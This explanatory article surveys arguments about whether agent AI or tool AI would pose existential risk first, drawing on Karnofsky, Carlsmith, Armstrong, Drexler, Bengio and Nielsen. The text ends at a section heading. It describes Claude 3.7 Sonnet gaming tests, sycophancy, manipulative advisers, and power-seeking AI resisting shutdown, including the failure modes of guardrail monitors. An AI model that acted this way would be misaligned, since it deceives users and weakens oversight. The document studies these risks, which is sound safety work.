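# Whether tool AI or agent AI poses existential risk first

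## What tool AI and agent AI are, and what the claim says

In writing on AI safety, a tool AI is a system that gives information, predictions or plans to a person, who decides whether to act on them. An agent AI pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps, with little human approval. A route planner is a tool AI, while a program that books a trip, pays for it and rebooks when a flight is cancelled is an agent AI.

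Some writers think that tools are safer than agents, that buyers and competing developers will prefer agents anyway, and that the first existential risk from AI will therefore come from agents. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Others expect a capable tool used by humans to cause a catastrophe sooner, or doubt that agents are worth so much more than tools.

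### Karnofsky's distinction

The terms go back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making future AI "Friendly". One part of that critique circulates under its own title. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) argues that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Its example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and get another. The program has no goal that the driver's choice could help or hinder, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

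Both kinds of system, on Karnofsky's account, start with the same step: calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects along the way and other actions that also score well. An agent carries the action out. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program a year earlier, in the emails between him and the programmer Jaan Tallinn that make up Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Simplified, it runs:

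```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, user's goal)
    keep the action with the highest score
report(best action)
```

Changing `report` to `execute` in the last line turns the tool into an agent. The prediction function, which is the hard part, is the same in both. Karnofsky concluded that a programmer who can separate the calculating from the acting can always leave the acting out. He also concluded that people should picture a general AI as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software worked that way. He assumed a fixed data set. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it.

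Tallinn pointed out that the change is just as easy to make in the other direction, because someone need only write a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. His example was a loop that queries the predictor for which packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such an extension was probably but not definitely simple. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the Singularity Institute, disputed the default itself.

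Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* illustrates the case for tool AI with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. An agent might immediately start carrying out the first plan. A tool would list both plans, and a person would choose the cure. Armstrong used the example to begin an argument against the idea, but it shows what the human decision is supposed to add.

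An oracle, meaning an AI that can only answer questions, resembles tool AI. Karnofsky distinguished the two because his tool had no goal, while the oracles he had read about did. They were either hostile agents confined to a box or agents whose goal was to answer helpfully. Other authors use "oracle" for any AI that answers questions, with or without a goal, so the word alone doesn't establish whether an AI has one.

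### Degrees of agency

There are many intermediate cases between `report` and `execute`. For example, a statistician planning a company's drug trial might ask an AI system how many patients the trial needs, then do everything else herself. She might instead ask for the whole protocol, including doses, hospitals, stopping rules and a budget. That is a much bigger answer, but the system is still a tool because she decides what to do with it.

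Now the company connects the system to its email and its accounts. The system drafts a letter to a hospital, and a manager approves it before it is sent. This arrangement, in which a person must approve each consequential step, is called a human in the loop. Later the manager approves letters in batches, and then approves only the payments. Finally, the company gives the system a budget and tells it to find out whether the drug works, and the system recruits patients, adjusts doses and hires contractors until it has a result. No single step turned the tool into an agent, but the number of consequential actions that nobody reviewed beforehand grew.

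*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's hypothetical example of what an extreme agent AI could do. A superintelligent system ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. If the system could only propose this plan, the statistician reading it would reject it.

Karnofsky foresaw some of this drift, suggesting that people might let a tool skip particular steps of human review in data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked. Human approval can also become a formality, as when a manager clicks "approve" on hundreds of letters an hour. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that if a person's part in a process does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a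 person or a machine performs it.

The AI model may be identical at every stage of the drug trial. The company changes the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and lets it call software tools. Software tools are programs such as browsers, code runners and statistics packages, and the term is easy to confuse with "tool AI". A system with fifty software tools and the freedom to act on its own is an agent AI, but one that searches a database to prepare an answer for a human reader is still a tool AI.

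"Agent" can describe how a system works internally as well as what it is allowed to do. Carlsmith's definition concerns how it works. A system that can only answer questions may count as an agent if it plans its answers in pursuit of some objective, while a text generator does not count merely because it writes an excellent business plan. The planning can also be spread across several components. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive made of separate modules that generate plans, predict earnings, check legality and assign sub-tasks. The system as a whole pursues the company's profit, although no single module does. So a system can be a tool in what it is allowed to do and an agent in how it works, and when people disagree about whether advice is safe, often one side is thinking of the system's permissions and the other of its workings.

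The evaluation group METR tracks the progress of AI systems by their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the tests to longer and more open-ended work. The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The models were weaker on tasks where success is hard to check, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

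### Misuse, misalignment and the pursuit of power

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add systemic risks, which arise from interactions among many AI systems and institutions and which no single actor intends. They call a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential if recovery would be impossible. They count extinction, a permanent loss of human control, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential outcomes.

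Misalignment differs from plain error. In Carlsmith's example, a system that trades shares is incompetent if it buys the wrong stock because it misjudged the market, but misaligned if a fault in its objectives leads it to competently do something its designers never wanted. A misaligned system need not threaten anyone's future. Carlsmith imagines a power-grid controller that, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town and leaves another dark. People suffer, but the controller doesn't try to stop the engineers who come to fix it.

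Carlsmith thinks existential danger appears when three conditions hold together:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, including what would happen if someone tried to switch the system off.

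A system that lacks one of these three properties is much less worrying. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, plans very well but models nothing beyond the board. A text predictor might model human politics in detail but never use that model to plan. A system that has all three properties, but whose objectives have gone wrong, could recognise that money, computing power and freedom from shutdown would serve those objectives, and it would have the skill to get them.

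Instrumental convergence links faulty objectives to power-seeking. It is the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, self-preservation and influence. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The players were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet the hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to move a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The result shows that agents can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it directly. It is weaker evidence about systems whose trainers actively discourage such behaviour, since OpenAI did not.

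Instrumental convergence also explains why Carlsmith treats agents as a different sort of hazard from a reactor meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable agent seeking power would actively work against the people trying to contain it. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

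Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but thinks little follows from this. Proponents of the risk argument would still have to show that agents will pursue power, and will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An artificial agent could likewise have several aims that limit one another. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused to give anyone tumours and explained why. This is some evidence that present models understand instructions better than the old thought experiments assumed, but the test is weak because the model was only answering a question, and a model may act differently with a budget and a deadline than its answers in conversation suggest.

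Carlsmith partly concedes the point, calling instrumental convergence an empirical claim and listing it among the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. If Thorstad is right, agents lack their most alarming feature, but they would still act on their mistakes without anyone checking first.

### The claim in its parts

The claim that agents bring existential risk first is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

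1. A tool AI is less dangerous than an agent AI of equal ability.
2. An agent AI is worth more to its owner than a tool AI of equal ability.
3. Competition therefore brings agents into use before tools become capable of causing an existential catastrophe.
4. So existential risk comes from agents first.

Karnofsky asserted the premise about danger in 2012, when he called general AI in tool mode "far more safe". Carlsmith supports the premise about value mainly by arguing that much of what people want done, from running experiments to selling products, consists of choosing actions by their consequences. He adds that he would find it a substantial comfort if planning agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. The premise about competition relies on economic selection, in which systems that bring more profit or advantage are built, bought and copied more than others. Tallinn described this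 in 2011, when he wrote that rival groups would feel enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is the best-known defence of the economic half of the argument. Grey and Segerie largely take the shift from tools to agents for granted.

Karnofsky's position shows that one can think tool AI is safer than agent AI without concluding that agent AI will pose existential risk first, since a safer tool can still be dangerous enough to pose that risk earlier. In the 2011 emails he called his Google Maps-style AI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about someone hooking it up to a runaway goal.

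"Before" can mean earlier in time or at a lower level of ability. Suppose, for simplicity, that ability runs along a single scale. Let *a* be the level at which agents could cause an existential catastrophe and *b* the level at which tools in human hands could. If agents are more dangerous than tools at every level, and danger rises with ability, then *a* is lower than *b*, so agents come first in the ability sense.

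Which comes first in time also depends on how far the agents in use lag behind the tools in use. Call this lag *d*. Agents reach their danger point, *a*, when tools are at *a* + *d*, so agents come first only if *a* + *d* is less than *b*, the danger point for tools. Suppose *a* is 60 and *b* is 80. With a lag of 10, agents become catastrophic when tools are at 70, so agents come first. With a lag of 30, tools reach 80 when agents are only at 50, so tools come first.

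The size of *d* depends on how easily a tool can be turned into an agent. If Tallinn's loop is trivial to write, every strong tool becomes an agent within a week, *d* is close to zero, and the two senses of "before" nearly coincide. The lag could be long if extended unattended work requires more reliability than single answers do, or if owners hesitate to hand over accounts and passwords. Using a single scale also favors the argument. Skill in designing a pathogen might make a tool catastrophic, while an agent that nobody can shut down would need to plan for months and stay undetected. A system could be very good at one of these and poor at the other.

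## Arguments about whether an AI that only advises is safer

The idea that a tool AI is less dangerous than an equally capable agent AI rests on two protections. A tool has no goal of its own to advance through its advice, so it has no reason to mislead anyone, and the person who receives the advice can refuse it. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has both protections.

Being able to refuse an AI's advice protects people less if the AI has an aim. An AI that predicts people's reactions well could choose whatever wording gets them to adopt its plan. Even an AI with no aim can be wrong, and refusing advice prevents only the errors that somebody notices.

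In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their case for non-agents on three "pillars" of agency. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness means preferring one state of the world to another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing any one of them should remove most of the danger. Restricting an AI to advice reduces its affordances but doesn't eliminate them, because people act on advice. The restriction doesn't by itself make the AI less goal-directed, and most objections to tool AI start from this point.

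*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) summarises a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that an oracle could be dangerous because it might recruit people as unwitting tools. To do that, it would have to model the outside world, form plans and talk with people. Drexler, an engineer who doubts that advanced AI has to take the form of agents, points out that a good engineering adviser would need all of these abilities too, so its designers could hardly leave them out.

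### Faults in a planner that never acts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky asks how each line of Karnofsky's short program would work. The program has to infer what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict each action's results, search for a good plan, and explain that plan to the user. Yudkowsky calls these four parts "magical", meaning that nobody has yet said how they work.

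Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. It is easy to count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took about thirty years to get from the first proofs to a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. On a question like how to cure a disease, a planner would return a plan that scores well and was easy for its search to reach, so the user's goal would only partly determine the plan.

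A program that explains its answers must choose among many possible explanations, so it needs a way to score them. Suppose the score is how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading the answer. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate, so the answer scores well.

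Other scores also have problems. A system that chooses explanations by how good the result is may tell the patient something false whenever believing it leads to a better result. One that chooses them by how happy the patient ends up may talk the patient into taking drugs.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that a safe planning oracle would need the same kind of specialist as a safe agent. He didn't say that any particular failure was certain, and he left open whether such an oracle might be the best design. Like a tool, an agent has to understand requests, model the world and search for plans, but it also acts on its mistakes. Faults in those three parts make both kinds of system less safe, and the tool keeps the advantage that somebody can read its plan before anything happens. The cheap-cure example is more damaging to the case for tools, because in that example reading the plan causes the harm.

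Language models have clarified one of the four parts since 2012. They usually interpret requests correctly, including limits the user didn't state, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad gave it Russell's cancer case. How a system should choose what to tell its reader is a more open question.

### Advice that people cannot check

A person can refuse bad advice only if they recognise it as bad. Yudkowsky writes that if someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn, the answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planning oracle offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user may insist on plans they can understand. But then the system has to select plans partly for how they seem to the user, which brings back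 the problem of scoring explanations.

People can often test a result without following the reasoning behind it. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells, then on mice, then on volunteers. Drexler adds that other AI systems can examine a proposal for risks and failure modes and report them to users and regulators. He regards human oversight as part of good design work, since the point of a design is to give people what they want.

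Testing works less well when the consequences of advice come late or all at once. For example, a government that asks an AI how to respond to a rival's rearmament can't test the advice first. Requiring the government's approval might do little more than delay the plan and record who approved it. A tool's safety advantage therefore depends on the question, and is smallest for large strategic questions, where a mistake could do the most damage.

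People also stop checking when it takes more time or effort than it seems to be worth. Yudkowsky notes that a computer reallocates its memory without anyone's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal using only the resources they control. These include money, energy and social influence, but also the AI itself, which may be more effective than any of the others. For almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This plan scores higher the more capable the AI is.

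In the drug trial, the company might ask for the cheapest way to finish by spring. The best answer could well be to let the system recruit the patients and adjust the doses itself, so even an honest system might recommend it.

A tool AI's plan could lead to an agent without explicitly recommending one. Armstrong imagines a complicated plan that creates an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the AI's software into an agent design. A plan could also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations, which would effectively make it an agent.

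One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on after the task ended. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only how long the tool runs. The tool can stop on time and still leave behind a plan that turns it into an agent. To rule this out, the developer would also have to limit the plan's effects, and nobody has a simple way to specify that limit.

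The argument needs only a search that ranks plans by their results, so the word "want" in Armstrong's title overstates it. Armstrong presented the argument as fairly weak and said that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. A developer can also leave the AI out of the list of resources. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that a system that designs experiments treat its own computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about. This should stop the system from proposing to rewrite or copy itself, but it is less effective against plans that make people dependent on its advice, since any useful adviser does that to some extent.

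### Goal-directed search inside the planner

A chess program searches for lines of play that win material and spends most of its time on the promising ones. This search is goal-directed, but the goal concerns only the board. A planner that could beat people at real-world strategy would have to search a model of the world in a similar way. Yudkowsky thinks it would also have to do original research and write its own code, as people did to solve the Rubik's Cube. The worry is that developers who train a system to produce excellent plans will end up with one that pursues some aim in the world, partly through what it tells its users.

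Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated this worry on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them, so they cannot make them docile just by wanting to, and that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. One example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code. Nobody asked it to cheat, but training rewards any cheating that the trainers fail to catch.

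Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating is good evidence that training on rewards can produce behaviour nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about advisers in general, because the model was working as an agent when it cheated, and its developers had trained it to complete tasks. A system trained only to predict might not develop the same behaviour.

Drexler expects selection for efficiency to make hidden aims less likely. The design system he describes has one component to talk with the client, another to turn the client's wishes into a technical specification, and another to generate and test candidate designs. Effort that a component spends on anything besides its own task is wasted, so developers who select for performance will tend to remove it. This argument is more convincing for narrow components than for today's language models, because a single model can do all of these jobs and its developers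 cannot easily tell which of its internal computations are off-task.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction can change the outcome once people hear it, an effect researchers call performative prediction. This is a problem even for an adviser with excellent knowledge and no hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that influences the election. Sometimes any one of several different forecasts would turn out to be correct if somebody published it.

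Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true probability of failure is 5%. A forecast of 20% or more makes them rush to withdraw, which raises the true probability to 99%. A common way to score forecasts is the squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0.

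| Published forecast | What depositors do | True probability of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.0099 |

The forecasts of 5% and 99% are both self-consistent, since each is correct if the AI publishes it, but 99% has the lower expected error. When a forecast *p* is correct, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, and a bank run makes failure almost certain. A developer who trained the AI on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore be training it to cause bank runs.

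Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the pressure can arise even without such training. A developer might keep several saved versions of a model and deploy the one whose published forecasts had the lowest error. That choice would also favour the version that caused the run.

One remedy is to train the system only on a fixed set of past data and then ask it a counterfactual question, such as how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast. Suppose the answer is 30%, because rumours are already circulating. Publishing that answer would still start a run, even though it is accurate. The 2025 paper suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

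In the 2026 version, the software around the predictor works out what would follow from publishing each forecast. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, and here it would presumably choose 5%. The software still influences whether the bank survives, but by rules that people wrote and can change.

### Drexler's conditional advice

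Several of these problems arise because an adviser can do better by changing what its client believes or does. Drexler thinks developers can remove that incentive. He distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *given that the client follows it*.

Suppose a treatment plan is worth 10 points if the patient follows it and nothing otherwise. An honest description persuades half of patients, while a description that hides a side effect persuades 90%. If the developer scores advice by its overall results, the honest description earns 5 points on average and the misleading one earns 9, so training favours concealment. If the developer scores the plan as if the patient will follow it, both descriptions earn 10, and the adviser gains nothing by hiding the side effect.

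Drexler would also have the adviser offer several options, with the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, and leave the choice to the client. An option qualifies if no alternative is better in every respect, so the adviser needs no single formula for what the client values.

This is a strong reply to the fear that an oracle must manipulate people to be useful. It also deals with the despairing patient, because a false prognosis that works by being believed is not a plan for the patient to follow. But it doesn't stop the adviser from suggesting bad plans. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding options that satisfy a request perversely depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. Armstrong's argument also still holds, since the best plan, assuming the client follows it, might be to turn the tool into an agent.

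An adviser scored on the average results of clients who took its advice could raise its score by discouraging clients with difficult cases from taking it, just as a surgeon can improve an operation's success rate by discouraging the sickest patients from having it. To avoid this, the developer has to base the score on an estimate of what would happen if the particular client followed the advice. That is harder to learn from records of past clients than the average result.

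Drexler himself cautions that if developers compete for users, the most popular systems may be the ones that give the most appealing advice. Appealing advice is often harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power.

Developers already commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which rewards the models for how their answers affect the raters. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and confirm their beliefs, as a current example of misalignment. A chatbot can therefore be a tool, in the sense that it only talks, and still have been rewarded in training for telling people what they want to hear.

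### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a highly intelligent AI that has no goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to do so, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A 2025 paper calls the design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries only to understand the world.

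The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about the causes of the observed data and gives each one a weight. An inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability that *Y* is true given *X*. In outline:

```
weight of a theory = 2^(-length in bits) × probability of the data under that theory
P(Y given X)       = weighted average of what the theories predict
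```

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Theories that fit the data better get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. This is Bayesian inference with a preference for simple theories. There are far too many theories to calculate the average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The world model can generate unlimited practice examples for that network, much as the rules of Go let AlphaGo's successors practise by playing against themselves.

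The system must also distinguish what people say from what is true. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, this establishes only that somebody wrote it. They may have written it because it is true, because they were ignorant, or because they had a motive for saying it. The system estimates the probability of each cause, and users ask it whether the statement is true, not what a person would say next.

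Bengio and colleagues think this kind of training is safer than the two usual kinds, reinforcement learning and imitation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise rewards, is like training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks for its trainer, but the grown bear may realise that it can just take the fish. A capable AI could learn that the surest way to get high rewards is to seize control of whatever delivers them, and then to prevent anyone from switching the AI off. Imitation avoids explicit rewards, but the people who wrote the training text had goals, sometimes lied, and generally wanted to stay alive, and a model that imitates them may do the same.

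For any consistent question put to an explainer, the data and the initial preference for simple theories determine a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained explainer can't choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it can make a reward-seeking system better at cheating. The explainer also starts afresh with each question, so it can't carry a long-term plan in memory from one question to the next.

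But real training is never perfect. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only in particular domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. No one knew whether the methods would work at the scale of the leading language models.

### Using a predictor to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents regardless of the risks, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

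Suppose the safety rules forbid "disrupting essential services", and the guardrail assigns a 70% probability to a narrow reading of that phrase and 30% to a broad one. It then estimates the chance that the patch would break the rules under each reading, say 0.1% for the narrow one and 20% for the broad one. The weighted average is about 6%. If the company accepts a risk of no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that used only the more likely reading would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed it.

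A non-agentic AI used as a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find harmful actions that look harmless. Developers of non-agentic AI would therefore have to keep up with developers of agents. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model, which would be quicker but could retain the human drives that the full design is supposed to avoid.

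LawZero's July 2026 paper develops the theory. Its main principle is consequence-invariant training, meaning the effects of a system's deployed answers never influence the training run that produced the system. The developer can record those effects as ordinary observations and include them in a later system's training data, but can't use them to reward or select the current system.

The paper also offers a mathematical reply to the worry about goal-directed search. To bring about a large disaster, a predictor behind a guardrail would usually have to underestimate the danger again and again, in a coordinated way. Few of the possible predictors would do that by chance, and consequence-invariant training gives no signal that leads towards them. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that

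```
probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

Here *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small, but the design still lacks a finished method for converting ordinary text into the required form, so their argument is about a type of system rather than a particular one. The bound doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. It covers a disaster that a single wrong answer could cause only if that answer was very far from the correct probability.

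Be Giant's enthusiastic November 2026 article reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Google's Gemini. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety would not depend on the predictor alone.

### Which objections Scientist AI answers

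Of the objections to advisory AI, the Scientist AI proposal best addresses self-fulfilling forecasts. Its consequence-invariant training removes the reward for making the world more predictable, and when several forecasts would each come true if published, the surrounding software handles the choice between them. The same training also addresses the cheap-cure example, at least in principle, because the system never learns to choose answers based on how the reader will act on them.

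A user can ask for the reasons behind an estimate, and then for the reasons behind those, but this only partly solves the problem of advice that people cannot check. The 2025 paper accepts that some of the network's quick estimates will remain hard to interpret, just as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgment. Users would have to rely partly on how accurate the system's past estimates turned out to be.

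The design's answer to the worry about hidden goals is its most ambitious and least certain. The 2025 paper argued that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and that even ten extra bits would divide the theory's weight by 1,024. This penalty helps only if the agenda does nothing to explain the data. People pursue goals, so a good theory of the world must describe many agents in detail, and the design relies on the system being able to represent them without acting like one. The bound in the 2026 paper applies wherever a dangerous pattern of answers comes from, but it depends on *R* and *C* being small.

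Armstrong's argument is weak against a system that only returns probabilities, because such a system proposes no plans. But plans are much of what people want from an adviser. Bengio and colleagues admit that asking Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, even without any reward. A user could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next and carry out each answer, as in Tallinn's loop. The safety of LawZero's design would then depend on the guardrail stopping dangerous plans and on the user leaving it switched on.

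## Arguments that a tool could cause the first catastrophe

An honest adviser with no aims of its own can still help its user do something terrible. Even Drexler, who prefers AI services to general-purpose agents, lists several ways services could do serious harm. They could empower people who already intend harm. They could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security, or supply addictive products that harm the people who enjoy them. Several connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to, and people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents. Of the items on this list, Drexler calls only such agents a possible existential risk.

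Other writers think a tool could lead to an existential catastrophe with no AI agent involved. They describe four routes, and each relies on at least one premise that is hard to defend.

### Dangerous knowledge

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligent AI will escape control, and too little about the power it would give to whoever uses it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

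1. An AI that understands the world well enough to be very useful can also find dangerous truths.
2. Among those truths is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people.
3. Some people will get an AI that reveals the recipe, whatever safeguards the leading developers use.
4. At least one of them will use it before anyone has an adequate defence.

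Quantum mechanics is the main example of how useful and dangerous truths go together. It led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had only the benefits.

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, doesn't remove this risk. An aligned AI may refuse a terrorist's request, but armed forces and some open-source developers want systems without such safeguards, which are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents took only a few hundred dollars. He also thinks that much alignment work increases the danger. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market product, and its success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence.

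Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, as Nielsen summarizes it, says that some technology inevitably ends humanity, even if it is expensive and difficult to make. Nielsen's own version is more extreme, because the technology is cheap and easy to make. Tool AI matters more in Nielsen's version. Only a few governments could make an expensive technology, and they can already hire good scientists, but the main thing missing for a cheap one is knowledge, which a tool supplies.

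Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. The world's vulnerability also depends on its institutions, which influence what people discover and how well they can defend themselves.

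The weakest premise is that a cheap recipe for immense destruction exists. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of one, and an acquaintance he respects finds the idea extremely unlikely, though neither can prove the other wrong. Nielsen offers fire as an example for people who feel that such destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire for free that kills many people and does billions of dollars of damage. But a fire goes out when it runs out of fuel, so the example shows only that cheap destruction can be very large.

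Nielsen thinks the strongest sceptical reply is that institutions adapt. Governments can control laboratory equipment and watch dangerous groups, and defenders will have AI too. Scientists also sometimes stop dangerous work voluntarily. Many who had been working towards mirror bacteria, a hypothetical engineered organism, publicly gave up the work after concluding that it might cause mass extinction.

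Nielsen agrees that this approach will work well in the short term. He is less confident about the longer term, because new defences often require a whole society to coordinate, and superintelligent AI might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do. Defence can also be expensive. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it, even though people had been developing that protection for millennia.

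It is also true that very few people want to end the world, but how much comfort this gives depends on how many people have the means. Suppose each actor with the means has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using them successfully. With *N* independent actors, the yearly risk is

```
1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^N
```

If each actor independently has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe with a tool, ten actors produce a risk of about one in a million, and ten million actors produce a risk of about 63%. The calculation illustrates why it matters whether a tool is cheap enough for many people to use. It isn't a forecast, because better defences would lower the chance for each actor.

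The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Their attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI will make such groups more competent. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because an organisation with money and trained scientists fell far short of its aim. Experiments on uplift could help estimate how much difference AI advice would have made.

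Nielsen's argument concerns a superintelligence that can act in the physical world, rather than tools specifically. In his main scenario, a cultist asks it to design a virus and then to help make and release it. A tool could supply only the design and the instructions. Nielsen also declines to say that misuse will come before loss of control, because he thinks the power matters more than who holds it. He gives a reason to think that tools become dangerous at some level of capability, but not that they will reach that level before agents reach theirs.

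### A person who does the planning

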